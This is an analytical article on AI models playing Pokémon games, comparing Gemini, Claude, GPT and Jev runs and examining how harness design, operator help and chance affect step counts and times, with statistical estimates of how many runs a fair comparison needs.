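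The series then moved to longer games. Karten and colleagues report that Gemini beat the Elite Four of Yellow Legacy on hard mode in August 2025 and completed Crystal in November. They describe the project as the first AI system to complete several Pokémon role-playing games. The word "several" matters because a small neural network trained specifically on Red had already beaten that game in February 2025. That network learned by trial and error within the game, so its success is little evidence of what a general language model can do.

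Zhang later returned to Blue with less help for the model. Bradshaw dates a successful run to about two months before Claude's victory and considers its harness comparable to Claude's. The harness had no minimap, no ready-made helpers for routes and boulder puzzles, and no prepared data on which tiles were walkable, but the model could write its own Python programs to find paths. Bradshaw relied on notes from the Twitch stream, the only public record he could quickly find. His post doesn't give the step count, the hours played, or the version of Gemini.

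### Gaps and conflicts in the Gemini figures

Forum users give 816 hours for the first Blue run, while *Gemini 2.5* gives 813. For the second run, some sources shorten 406.5 hours to 406. Both differences are less than half a percent and don't affect any comparison. The table uses Google's figures because they come with start and end dates.

The first run's step count has a more serious gap. In April 2025, a chart from Google put the run at about 485 hours, while the timer on the stream showed only about 440. Zhang explained that the timer and step counter hadn't been active for roughly the first 48 hours. He corrected the timer but left the step counter unchanged because nobody knew how many actions were missing.

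The dates support the corrected time. About 840 hours lie between 28 March and 2 May, so a timer that missed the first two days would have ended near 790 hours. The published 813 hours must therefore include most or all of those two days. The step total of about 106,500 is probably too low. If Gemini acted at its later average pace during the gap, the counter missed about 6,700 actions, and the true total is closer to 113,000. The average time per action would then fall from 28 seconds, which was calculated from the full time and the incomplete count, to about 26.

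The date of the Crystal run is uncertain too. Zhang writes in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* that he started the race between the two models the day after publishing his first impressions of Gemini 3 Pro. Google released that model on 18 November 2025, and 424.5 hours is almost 18 days. Unless Zhang had early access, the race can't have ended before December, yet the paper he co-wrote gives November. That date may refer to an earlier point in the game, such as the credits, or to a separate run.

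Karten and colleagues say in their abstract that Gemini completed Crystal "without a lost battle", but later in the paper they limit this to battles at the end of the game. The narrower claim is safer to quote.

Sources disagree more sharply about how Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the race. AIgazine writes that it finished the game at about 42,108 turns, whereas Quantum Zeitgeist reports that it earned only four badges. Both could be right if Gemini 2.5 Pro kept playing after Gemini 3 Pro won. But it had spent 16,403 turns in the loop at the lighthouse before the fourth badge, which would leave fewer than 26,000 for the rest of the game. Outside the lighthouse, it would have had to play almost as efficiently as Gemini 3 Pro, which needed 24,178 turns for the whole game.

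Quantum Zeitgeist also mentions estimates that Gemini 3 Pro was about eight times as fast as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such estimates would be unnecessary if both models had finished, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's run is best treated as unfinished. AIgazine may have mistaken the last point on a progress chart for the end of the game.

A research paper from 2026 mentions that Gemini 3 Pro completed a Pokémon game in 173 hours, and raises the question of whether this was better than Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road. It is unclear which game this was. The figure can't be for the full Crystal run, which took about 424.5 hours. It could be the time to Crystal's credits, or the time for the Blue run on the weaker harness, whose dates roughly fit. If the game was Blue, Gemini 3 Pro finished in less than half the time of Gemini 2.5 Pro's second run, and with less help from the harness. If it was Crystal, the figure can't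 be compared with either Blue run.

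## How the harness changes the figures

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* a year before any Claude model finished the nearly identical *Pokémon Red*, but it also had more help from its harness. Some of its lead probably came from that help, and neither the step counts nor the times show how much.

A harness can reduce the number of replies a model needs or shorten the wait for each reply, but these two goals often conflict. For example, a helper that plans a long route may replace twenty of the main model's replies, but the plan can take far longer to produce than an ordinary move.

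### What each part saves

A harness that describes the screen in text saves steps that a model would waste by misreading the image. In the trials behind *Research Notes*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 usually began Red by walking to the bed or a plant, mistaking it for the staircase. They then took 50 to 70 actions, sometimes more, to find the real stairs. Giving them the coordinates of the stairs could cut this to a few steps.

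Many harnesses also colour the tiles the trainer can walk on, which can make part of the game unnecessary. Human players normally get the move Flash to light up Rock Tunnel, a dark cave. A commenter on Bradshaw's post pointed out that Claude didn't need it, because the harness highlighted the walkable tiles in the dark. Opus 4.7 went to get Flash anyway and lost time.

Maps and notes save steps on a second visit to an area. A map that fills in as the trainer explores shows which parts are still unexplored, and notes can record what a map can't, such as which switch opens which door.

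Helper models move trial and error out of the step count. If the main model experiments with a boulder puzzle in the game, every push counts as a step, and a bad push may mean starting the puzzle again. A helper can try the same pushes in its reasoning, which uses tokens and time but adds no steps.

Other parts of a harness can help in battle. Karten and colleagues describe a hand-built harness with a chart of which attack types beat which, a damage calculator and a prepared list of objectives. The game sends a defeated trainer back to the last Pokémon Center, so a model that wins a battle at the first attempt avoids the return walk.

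Letting a model send several button presses at once reduces the step count most directly, but models differ in how much they use this option. Hu told every model to send one to five presses at a time. Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.3 per call, Claude Opus 4.8 never sent more than three in his informal trials, and a small Qwen model sent a single press 60% of the time.

The label "vision-only" doesn't reliably indicate what information a harness gives the model. Hu examined nine open-source harnesses and found that only one gave the model nothing but screenshots. That harness had no memory and stopped after 100 turns. Some of the others were described as showing the model only the screen, but they copied the trainer's coordinates from the console's memory into every request, and one never sent the model the screenshot.

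### Claude's and Gemini's harnesses in spring 2025

The two streams that people compared most in early 2025 gave their models different kinds of help:

| | Claude Plays Pokémon | Gemini Plays Pokémon |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Screenshot with walkable and blocked tiles in different colours | Screenshot with a grid and more detailed text labels |
| Map | No text map of the explored area | Text map that filled in during exploration |
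| Routes | Tool that walked to a chosen tile on the screen | From 14 April, a helper that planned routes across explored areas |
| Memory | Summaries and a store of notes that the model maintained | Summaries about every 100 actions, but no notepad |
| Review | Second copy of Claude that criticised the play | Second copy of Gemini that criticised the play |

The two route-finding tools differed greatly in range. A Game Boy screen shows an area ten tiles wide and nine high, with the trainer near the middle, so Claude's tool could move the trainer at most five tiles sideways per call. Crossing a cave 40 tiles wide would take at least eight calls, even in a straight line. Claude also had to work out which visible tile lay on the way to an off-screen exit.

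Gemini's helper could plan a whole route at once. It imitated breadth-first search in text, listing the tiles one move from the trainer, then those two moves away, and so on until it reached the goal. Gemini used it to solve the floor maze in the Rocket Hideout. The harness didn't allow the helper to route through unexplored tiles, so it saved no turns on a first visit. On later visits, Gemini might need only a turn or two to cross a maze that had kept Claude stuck for a day.

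The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* says the text map compensates for Gemini's lack of human-like spatial awareness. On his *Gemini Plays Pokemon* page, Zhang writes that Claude's framework had many shortcomings and that he wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools.

In mid-April 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude in about a third as many actions. The harness is one explanation, but there are others. To progress, Claude had to cut down a small tree that it had trouble telling from ordinary trees. *Research Notes* suggests that this tree might be the only reason Gemini was ahead, though its author hadn't yet tested whether Gemini could recognise it. Bradshaw's post instead credits Gemini's memory of the game, because Gemini already knew that a tree on the east side of Cerulean City marked the way out. If either explanation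 is right, much of Gemini's lead came from getting past one obstacle rather than from playing better overall.

### Three models on one basic harness

The trials in *Research Notes* removed many of these differences. Their anonymous author took the simplified harness that David Hershey had released and ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on it in spring 2025. Whenever a model got into difficulty, the author added something and watched whether it helped:

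| Addition | What improved | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid coordinates on the screenshot | Claude could tell which tile was which | It still used the navigation tool only now and then |
| Permanent labels for places | Claude stopped forgetting where it had seen the Pokémon Center | A wrong label could distract it for hundreds of actions |
| Marks on visited tiles | Slightly less repeated exploration | Models often ignored the marks |
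| Colours for walkable and blocked tiles | Fewer attempts to walk through tables and walls | Models still took open ground for a building |
| A critic at each summary | Models escaped more of their loops | The critic sometimes repeated a false claim from the main model |
| Text maps drawn by the model | Nothing | The maps had inconsistent coordinates and probably did harm |

The wording of the instructions also mattered. In Viridian Forest, the maze before the first gym, Claude made better use of the marks on visited tiles when the author told it to do a "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before going back to the last fork. Claude made a credible attempt but lost confidence just short of the exit.

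When the harness didn't give the models the name of their current location, they invented one and acted on it. Even when it did, they often argued that the harness must be wrong, until the author told them that the name came straight from the console's memory and that they had to trust it absolutely.

o3's main fault was that it kept relying on its own earlier mistakes, and no addition to the harness fixed this. It once got the position of the first Pokémon wrong by two tiles and wandered around Professor Oak's laboratory for hundreds of actions, although the screen showed that nothing was there. Another time it used about 800 actions and $100 on something it had misidentified as a Pokémon Center. Claude was better at detecting when an earlier statement made no sense. But o3 produced some of the best play in the trials, including the only time a model went straight to the bedroom stairs.

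The author wasn't convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude on this shared harness. This is some evidence against attributing the gap between the two streams to the models, but it is limited because the trials were informal and mostly covered the opening of the game.

The harness also differed slightly among the three models. Claude received the game data as about seven separate pieces of text. Gemini didn't consistently take the picture into account unless the text came as one long piece, followed by the picture. o3 often overlooked data returned by a tool call, so the author put it in a follow-up message. A single format would have made at least one model play worse for reasons unrelated to the game.

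### Changes and hints during a run

A harness that changes partway through makes even a single run hard to interpret. Zhang added the route-planning helper 17 days into Gemini's 35-day first run, and later added another for the boulder puzzles of Victory Road. The total of about 106,500 actions therefore includes weeks of play without tools that the second run had from the start. The second run needed about a third as many actions, but it also used a newer version of Gemini, so the drop can't be credited to either change alone.

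Zhang rejects the charge of cheating. He says he stepped in to improve Gemini's decision-making in general, and that Claude's harness had gone through similar refinements before its stream began. He says the hint about the key was the only exception. But when Gemini was stuck in the Rocket Hideout, he also told it to stay on one floor and solve the maze there. That instruction was more specific than his account suggests, though it probably saved no steps, because Gemini left the floor anyway.

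The comparison with Claude's earlier refinements is only partly fair. Refinements made before a run can't respond to where the model gets stuck during it. An operator who changes the harness during a run has already identified the problem, which is often the hardest part of escaping a loop. Karten and colleagues call the Gemini experiments "human-in-the-loop", and their own self-rewriting harness automates the operator's part.

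Operators also use what they learn from one run to change the harness for the next. Bradshaw suspects that Hershey added the zoom tool for Opus 4.7 because two earlier models had failed to make out the floor switches in Victory Road, but Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in. One commenter thought a less conspicuous change had mattered more. The harness now let Claude press A several times in one step during menus and dialogue, so it could run from Victory Road's many random battles in fewer steps and with less clutter in its context.

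These details don't explain why Opus 4.7 finished Red when Opus 4.6 hadn't. Finding out would require running Opus 4.6 on the newer harness, and according to Bradshaw's post, nobody knows for certain how earlier models would do on it.

### Finishing Red by choosing from a list

In September 2026, two developers finished Red with Jev, a model from the start-up TypeSafe AI that cannot read the screen or write a sentence. Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* explains that Jev takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns the probability that each one is correct. According to Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the model deliberately gives up writing text to gain speed. TypeSafe AI says it is about a hundred times faster than existing language models.

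Christian Mathiesen, who works at the software company Frigade, first let the AI decision model Jev choose which buttons to press in Pokémon Red. According to Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, that version never left Pallet Town, where the game begins. He then built a harness that read the game's memory, listed the legal options and had Jev pick one. With this harness, Jev reportedly finished the game in 37 hours and 40 minutes, after 16,150 decisions, at a cost of $1.65. The cost fits his estimate of $1 to $1.70 for 24 hours of play.

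If these totals are right, Jev's would be the fastest published run of Red or Blue, more than four times as fast as GPT-5's. It would rank second by steps, behind GPT-5 and ahead of o3, with fewer than half as many as Gemini's second run through Blue. But Jev was given a short list of sensible actions, while GPT-5 and o3 had to respond to a changing game in their own words. Jev's time is also low because it answers quickly. Its decisions averaged 8.4 seconds each, including the time the game took to carry them out.

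On the project's web page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen has Professor Oak explain that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The next line advertises Frigade, which sells an assistant that guides people through software, so he had a commercial reason to stress the guide. His failed first version still supports the point. Changing the harness, with the same model and game, took Jev from never leaving the first town to beating the Champion.

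In Andrew Boyd's version, a second AI system kept rewriting the harness during play, which raises a different problem. Boyd founded Standard Agents, which sells a platform for building AI agents. TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un’IA con l’aiuto di Claude Opus 5* dates his announcement of the project to 17 September. Jev entered the Hall of Fame on 23 September, according to the project's own page.

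Claude Opus 5 read the game log throughout the run. When Jev got stuck, Claude changed the options on the list, their wording or the facts that came with them, but it didn't press buttons or choose moves. Viewers sent tips in the chat, and the useful ones also went into the options. By the end, the project's list of changes had 474 entries, most of which described a failure and its fix.

The failures suggest that Jev could do little without this help. It walked into a closed entrance in the rooms of Lorelei, the first of the Elite Four, 53 times, and it went up and down one ladder in Rock Tunnel 124 times in ten minutes. After beating all four members of the Elite Four, it lost to the Champion's Alakazam and had to fight all of them again, but it won later the same day.

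Boyd's run took about six days, roughly the same as GPT-5's week. The similar times are weak evidence about the two models, because Opus 5, Boyd and the audience did much of the problem-solving in Boyd's run. A step count would be even less informative. To stop Jev's loops, the harness switched from about one decision a second to one every six seconds, which cut an hour of play from roughly 3,600 decisions to 600.

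Tom's Hardware compares Jev's success with the record of Claude Opus 4.5, which still hadn't finished Red in January 2026. That comparison was out of date by September, because Opus 4.7 had finished the game in May. Opus 4.7 also played from the screen, without another model rewriting its options during the game.

### Two settings that tripled a score

A harness can also affect results through settings that viewers never see. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The benchmark scores a model on how efficiently it uses its actions compared with people, so the scores depend on a kind of step count.

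OpenAI attributed much of the problem to how the official harness handled the model's memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. The model also wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to work out the game again each time. In a Pokémon run, the same change could reduce both the number of steps and the time per step.

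OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and it chose settings that match how it trains and sells its models. It reports one result for the two settings together, so the effect of each is unclear. But the model and the games stayed the same, so a better model can't explain the rise.

More memory can help one model keep a good plan but make another persist in a false belief. In *Research Notes*, o3 stuck to its mistakes partly because it was especially good at keeping track of its context. *Research Notes* suggests that o3 might need its whole context wiped about every 1,000 steps if it hasn't left a location.

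### Whether help from the harness should count

Hu argues that a run with an elaborate harness measures the engineer and the model together, and that the way to measure the model alone is to remove the aids layer by layer. Jev is the extreme case. A ranking by hours would put it above GPT-5, although the harness handled almost everything difficult about the game.

The usual reply is that a harness is part of any useful agent. Nobody uses a language model without software that at least passes it the earlier conversation. Zhang defends his text map on similar grounds, saying that people naturally build a map in their heads and that current language models can't do so on their own. It would also be hard to rank models without a harness, since models without one made almost no progress in the PokéAgent competition.

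Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Hu wants to know what a model can see, remember and work out by itself, which calls for a minimal harness that is the same for every model. Somebody building a product wants to know what a developer can achieve with the model, so it is reasonable to give each model the harness that suits it best. OpenAI takes this second view when it recommends comparing models with the settings used in real products. On that view, Jev's run is a success and was very cheap, though its cost should include the developer's work.

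Some people have tried to draw a line between acceptable and excessive help. *Research Notes* considers it fair to make up for poor vision and missing long-term memory, as long as the model still makes most of the decisions. But navigation proved so difficult that its author began planning a separate copy of Claude only to give directions, and admitted that this was a lot of spoon-feeding. A more practical test is whether the same part of the harness would help in another game. Summaries and notes would, but a tool built for the boulders of Victory Road mostly wouldn't, and a hint about one character in the Rocket Hideout certainly wouldn't.

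Removing the harness doesn't remove all outside help either, because models have read about these games. Hu told Fable 5 not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but it still wrote in its notes which city to visit, whom to talk to there and that it should collect a parcel, 141 turns before it received the parcel. Remembering a walkthrough saves a model steps in much the same way as getting one from the harness.

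## How much a single run depends on chance

The same model on the same harness would not take the same number of steps twice. Nobody appears to have published two full runs under identical conditions, so the size of this variation is uncertain. The evidence comes from incidents within single runs and from repeated trials of a game's opening.

### Where two runs part ways

A language model generates text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same screenshot can therefore produce "up" in one run and "left" in another. The trainer then stands on a different tile, which changes the next screenshot, and the runs diverge. In the trials behind *Research Notes*, o3 walked straight to the bedroom stairs on one try but spent hundreds of actions wandering the same room on another,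 mistaking the bed for a staircase.

The game also adds randomness. In their paper on the PokéAgent competition, Karten and colleagues treat movement in *Emerald* as largely deterministic and battles as random. A trainer who walks into a wall always stops, but wild Pokémon appear at random in caves and tall grass, attacks sometimes miss, and damage varies from hit to hit.

Bad luck in battle can also make later play worse. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report describes what it calls "agent panic". When the team was weak from fighting, Gemini kept repeating that it had to heal or escape, and its reasoning got noticeably worse. It also stopped using its route-finding tool for long stretches. A few missed attacks could therefore lead to many extra steps of bad navigation.

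Some accidents have nothing to do with skill. On the Cycling Road in *Blue*, a slope keeps pushing the trainer south. Two tiles there are open only to the north, and a player can leave them only by pressing buttons faster than Gemini's harness allowed. Gemini landed on one of these tiles and spent four hours trying to get off. It escaped because it had earlier taught one of its Pokémon Fly, a move that carries the trainer to any town already visited. Without Fly, the run would probably have needed help from the operator.

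The Safari Zone holds two moves that the player needs to finish the game. Each visit costs 500 units of the game's money and ends after 500 paces, so a player who fails too often can run out. In its first run through *Blue*, Gemini wasted one visit because its bag happened to be full and it couldn't accept an item it needed. Gemini took 17 attempts to get both moves in that run and five in the second. The model and the harness had changed in between, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to luck.

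Choices made in the first few minutes matter too. Professor Oak offers three Pokémon with different strengths, and Charmander, the fire type, is weak against the water Pokémon of Misty, the second gym leader. In one run Gemini chose Charmander, lost to Misty, and spent more than 24 hours training two other Pokémon for the rematch, about 6% of the time its second run took for the whole game. When Google compared several Gemini models on one harness, every run in its chart began with Charmander, which removes this source of variation.

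### How a false belief can hold a run for days

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's crossings of Mt. Moon show how much time a model can lose to one wrong idea. According to viewers, Claude took 78 hours to get out of the cave in its second public run and 69 hours in its third. Those two times are close, but Julian Bradshaw wrote in April 2025 that the time varied wildly between attempts, depending on how Claude happened to wander. The time also varied within the third run. When Claude had to cross the cave again, it got stuck and returned to the entrance more than 100 times using a Pokémon's Dig move.

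The first crossing of Mt. Moon in the third run took so long partly because the road is called Route 4 on both sides of the mountain. Claude knew that Route 4 led to the next city, and concluded that it could get there without going through the cave. Several times it wandered into the cave, made good progress, and then deliberately let its whole team faint so that the game would return it to the Pokémon Center outside. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports that Claude then deleted its notes on the cave, wrongly believing that it had already got through. The loop ended when the second copy of Claude, which criticised the play, noticed it.

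Gemini had a similar problem with a guard who blocks the road until the player brings him a drink. In *Blue* the drink comes from a vending machine, but in the remake *FireRed* the guard wants an item called Tea. Gemini mixed up the two games and spent many hours looking for Tea, which doesn't exist in *Blue*. For the second run, Gemini was instructed to play as if it knew nothing about the game. Google says this seems to have prevented several such mistakes, though it may also have deprived Gemini of some useful knowledge.

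These beliefs last because they are carried forward in summaries, notes and lists of goals, a problem Google calls "context poisoning". Good notes also last this way, which makes them very valuable, but whether a model writes or keeps one is partly luck. A commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* recalls that Opus 4.6 once wrote down what the floor switches in Victory Road looked like. The note helped with later puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its memory.

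### A few obstacles take most of the steps

Claude Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, outside the gym of Erika, the fourth leader in *Red*. The trainer has to cut down a small tree to get in. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, the model circled the building and tried to walk through its walls and cut through its roof. It then gave up and went to the Rocket Hideout. About 13,000 steps later, it came back and found the tree almost immediately.

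The model had not changed in the meantime, so a luckier run might have found the tree on the first day. The model could also have got through the Rocket Hideout faster. It spent about 9,000 of those 13,000 steps trying to get past a single spot, where the only way forward was over two arrow tiles to the trainer's left. It stood there dozens of times but seemed to notice the arrows fewer than five times.

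Later obstacles made both of these stalls look small:

| Obstacle in Opus 4.5's run | Steps | Share of 230,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Outside Erika's gym | about 8,000 | 3% |
| One spot in the Rocket Hideout | about 9,000 | 4% |
| Silph Co. | just over 50,000 | 22% |
| Safari Zone | about 8,000 | 3% |
| Mansion on Cinnabar Island | 112,000 | 49% |
| Everything else | about 43,000 | 19% |

Chance played a large part in the two biggest numbers. Opus 4.5 left Silph Co. only because, on one of its many trips past the key card, it picked the card up for no apparent reason. If every trip has the same small chance of success, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average. If the average stay in Silph Co. were 50,000 steps, one run in twenty would take fewer than 2,600 steps, and another one in twenty would take more than 150,000.

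Totals made up of such waits are skewed, with most runs falling below the average and a few taking far longer. The average of a handful of runs therefore depends heavily on whether one of them had a long stall, so the median is a safer summary.

### When a long game averages luck out

A full game contains hundreds of random battles, and the good and bad luck in them mostly cancels out. Luck in getting past obstacles would also mostly cancel out if the obstacles were numerous, independent and about equally long. With 25 such obstacles, each as unpredictable as the one in the Silph Co. example, the standard deviation of the total would be only 20% of its average.

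Opus 4.5's obstacles were far from equal, and applying the same reasoning to their shares in the table gives a standard deviation of about 54% of the total. That is probably too high, because it treats each observed wait as the average for its obstacle. If waits are exponential, this overstates the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by a factor of two on average, so the corrected standard deviation is about 38%. This is a rough estimate from one unfinished run, but it shows why even a game of 230,000 steps can be unpredictable.

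A longer game doesn't reduce the percentage variation caused by a problem that lasts for the rest of the game. A weak team makes every later battle slower, so its effect grows along with the total. Suppose luck at individual obstacles varies the total by 20% and team quality independently varies it by 30%. The combined spread is then about 36%. A game with four times as many obstacles would halve the variation from obstacles to 10%, but the combined spread would fall only to 32%.

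Because its team was weak, Gemini needed seven tries to beat the Elite Four and the Champion at the end of its second run through *Blue*. In one of the failed tries, the Champion had only one Pokémon left. A model with a constant one-in-seven chance of winning would win on the first try 14% of the time and need more than 14 tries 12% of the time. The real chances changed between tries, since a team gains strength from fighting and a model can buy better supplies. After narrowly losing to the Champion, Opus 4.7 stocked up on healing items and won within a couple of tries.

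Opus 4.7 may also have been lucky that none of its Pokémon could learn Dig when it found the item that teaches the move. It later threw the item away to make room in its bag. Earlier Claude models had used Dig to leave caves whenever they got confused, which reset the puzzles they had partly solved. One commenter on Bradshaw's post considers not having Dig an important piece of luck. Another thinks Dig would only have slowed Opus 4.7 down, because it kept good enough notes to solve the Victory Road puzzles again.

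### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the natural logarithm of a run's length follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. Logarithms suit run lengths because delays tend to multiply, and logarithms make skewed totals more symmetrical. If *s* is 0.4, a value assumed for illustration, about two thirds of runs take between 0.67 and 1.5 times as long as the median run.

If two equally good models play one run each, the longer run will, 95% of the time, exceed the shorter by no more than this factor:

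**largest ratio = e^(1.96 × √2 × s)**

The 1.96 comes from the 95% range of a normal distribution, and the √2 accounts for variation in both runs. With *s* at 0.4, the result is 3.0, so one model could appear three times as fast as another without being any better.

Repeated runs narrow this down. To detect a true ratio *r* between two models, each of them needs about this many runs:

**runs per model = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ (ln r)²**

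The 0.84 stands for 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. The usual 5% threshold for a false alarm applies. The answer depends strongly on the assumed spread:

| Assumed *s* | Largest ratio from luck alone (95%) | Runs per model to detect a factor of 2 | Runs per model to detect a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2 | 4 |
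| 0.4 | 3.0 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 5.3 | 12 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 21 | 62 |

Doubling the spread quadruples the number of runs needed. The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the formula assumes that the experimenter knows *s*. An experimenter who estimates *s* from the same few runs should add at least one or two runs per model.

An *s* of 0.4 is in line with the 38% estimated from Opus 4.5's stalls, but it may be too low for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run to the first gym of *Emerald* took 3.2 times as long as its fastest. With an *s* of 0.4, a gap that large would typically appear only over nine or ten runs. The spread also differs between models. In *Continual Harness*, Karten and colleagues found that the results of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash varied widely when it rewrote its own harness, while Gemini 3 Pro's median run reached at least 96% of the *Emerald* milestones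 on every version they tested.

On this assumption, luck could account for even GPT-5's lead over o3, which took 2.8 times as many steps on *Red*. The true ratio of o3's steps to GPT-5's could be anywhere from 0.9 to 8.5. GPT-5 was probably more efficient, but one run each isn't enough to establish by how much.

The calculation also assumes that every run finishes and that operators publish all of them. One completed run in one attempt is compatible with a model that finishes only 2.5% of the time, while ten out of ten would put the completion rate above 69%. If an operator made five attempts and published only the fastest, the published figure would typically be about 37% below the model's median, assuming *s* is 0.4. Hu noted in *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* that Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it made for Claude Fable 5's run through *FireRed*, so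 readers can't rule out that the run was the fastest of several.

Stopping unlucky runs has a similar effect. The operator of the Claude stream, who had remarked that some runs are cursed, ended its first public run after the model's notes filled with false claims. But a run that looks hopeless can recover. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* recounts that viewers of Opus 4.5's much later run repeatedly declared it doomed and asked the developer to step in, but the model then stumbled on the solution.

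### Ten playthroughs and what they would cost

Bradshaw judged in April 2025 that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs. He expected these to take perhaps a year, by which time newer models would have replaced the ones being tested. His estimate was realistic, since ten consecutive runs as long as Gemini's first would have taken 339 days.

He didn't explain how he arrived at ten, or whether he meant ten for each model. If *s* is 0.4, ten runs per model would reliably detect a factor of about 1.65. Five per model, or ten in total, would detect a factor of 2.

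The other obstacle to repeating runs was money. The trials in *Research Notes* cost about $30 per 2,000 steps, although the same author's estimate for Mt. Moon works out at twice that rate. At those rates, ten runs of 106,500 steps would have cost between $16,000 and $32,000. The operators of the three main streams each get free tokens for only one company's models, so they could repeat a run by one of those models for free but would have to pay to test other companies' models.

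No published set of full-game runs has since met Bradshaw's standard. Gemini's two runs through *Blue* come closest to a repeat, but they used different versions of both the model and the harness. In May 2026, a commenter on Bradshaw's post about Opus 4.7 still described Pokémon as "too long and expensive to run" as a rigorous benchmark.

The time needed to repeat runs has become much less of a problem. GPT-5.1 reportedly needed 108 hours for *Crystal*. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* gives a step count of 9,454 for that run, but still no end point. If the time is right, ten such runs would take 45 days one after another, but in parallel they would take only as long as the slowest one. The operator of a live stream that shows one run at a time has little reason to do this, and usually moves on when a new model appears.

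It is less clear that the cost per run has fallen. At list prices, Gemini 3 Pro's run through *Crystal* would have cost roughly $2,000 to $4,700. At that price, six runs with each of two models would cost $24,000 to $56,000, and sixteen runs with each would cost $64,000 to $150,000. Those are large sums for a hobbyist, but an AI company that advertises its Pokémon results could afford them.

Researchers have instead repeated shorter stretches. Karten and colleagues ended the PokéAgent competition at the first gym to keep costs reasonable, and Fujinuma and colleagues also stop at the first badge. *Continual Harness* goes somewhat further, with at least three runs for each combination of model and harness. The median cost of a 24-hour run of *Emerald* with Gemini 3 Pro was $215 on the bare harness and $130 on the self-rewriting one that started from scratch. At those prices, twelve runs cost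 between about $1,600 and $2,600, little more than the lowest estimate for a single run through *Crystal*. But these shorter runs cover only the early game, and Opus 4.5 spent most of its steps on *Red* in two buildings that come much later.

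## Comparing models on the same harness

In late 2025, Joel Zhang had Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Crystal* at the same time on the same harness. This is the closest to a controlled experiment of the full-game comparisons. Researchers have compared more models on shared harnesses, but mostly over the opening hours of *Emerald* and *Blue*.

### Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro

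Zhang writes in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* that he raced the two models live on stream in the Gemini Plays Pokémon harness. He had refined that harness over months while earlier Gemini models played, so if it suited one model better, that was probably the older 2.5 Pro.

Gemini 3 Pro beat the game's hidden final opponent after 24,178 turns, about 17 days and 1.88 billion tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro won only four of the sixteen badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist, so the two runs can be strictly compared only up to the fourth badge. AIgazine describes a chart on which Gemini 3 Pro reached each milestone in fewer turns, but the figures it quotes are for the end of the race. The clearest figure for the part of the game both models played is the 16,403 turns Gemini 2.5 Pro spent in its loop at the lighthouse, which is 68% of what Gemini 3 Pro needed for the whole game.

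前沿哨所's *AI Agent Showdown* (2025), a summary of Zhang's post on a Chinese website, reports that Gemini 3 Pro used half the turns and 60% fewer tokens, but doesn't specify the milestone up to which they were counted. If the figures are totals from the end of the race, they compare a finished game with one that was just over a quarter complete.

Quantum Zeitgeist also projects that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed 69 days and 15 billion tokens to finish, but doesn't show the calculation. Simple scaling gives about the same number of days. Gemini 2.5 Pro won four of the sixteen badges in the 17 to 18 days of the race, so at the same pace it would have needed 68 to 72 days to win them all. If the token figure was scaled the same way, the model had used about 3.75 billion tokens when the race ended.

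This arithmetic also helps with the disputed figure of 42,108 turns, which AIgazine gives as Gemini 2.5 Pro's total when it finished the game. If the model had needed 69 days for 42,108 turns, each turn would have taken 142 seconds, at least three and a half times its average on *Blue*. But if 42,108 was Gemini 2.5 Pro's turn count when Gemini 3 Pro won, its turns averaged 36 seconds, which is between the averages of its two *Blue* runs, and used about 89,000 tokens each, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 78,000. The figure is therefore most likely Gemini 2.5 Pro's turn count when the race ended, at which point it had four badges. This is an inference from the totals, and Zhang is not known to have confirmed it.

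The projection is crude because it assumes another stall like the one at the lighthouse for every four badges. If that stall was one-off bad luck, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed about 119,000 turns and 50 days for the full game, instead of 168,000 turns and 70 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro might also never have finished. The claim that Gemini 3 Pro was eight times as fast probably comes from the same projection, since 15 billion tokens is eight times 1.88 billion. Measured in days, the projection makes Gemini 3 Pro only four times as fast.

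Even the lower estimate of 119,000 turns is 4.9 times Gemini 3 Pro's total. Luck alone would not normally produce a gap that large between two equally good models, if run lengths vary as much as the previous section assumed. The race is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was better at this game on this harness, but it doesn't reliably show how many times better. The completion times in hours probably understate the gap, because the newer model had more downtime.

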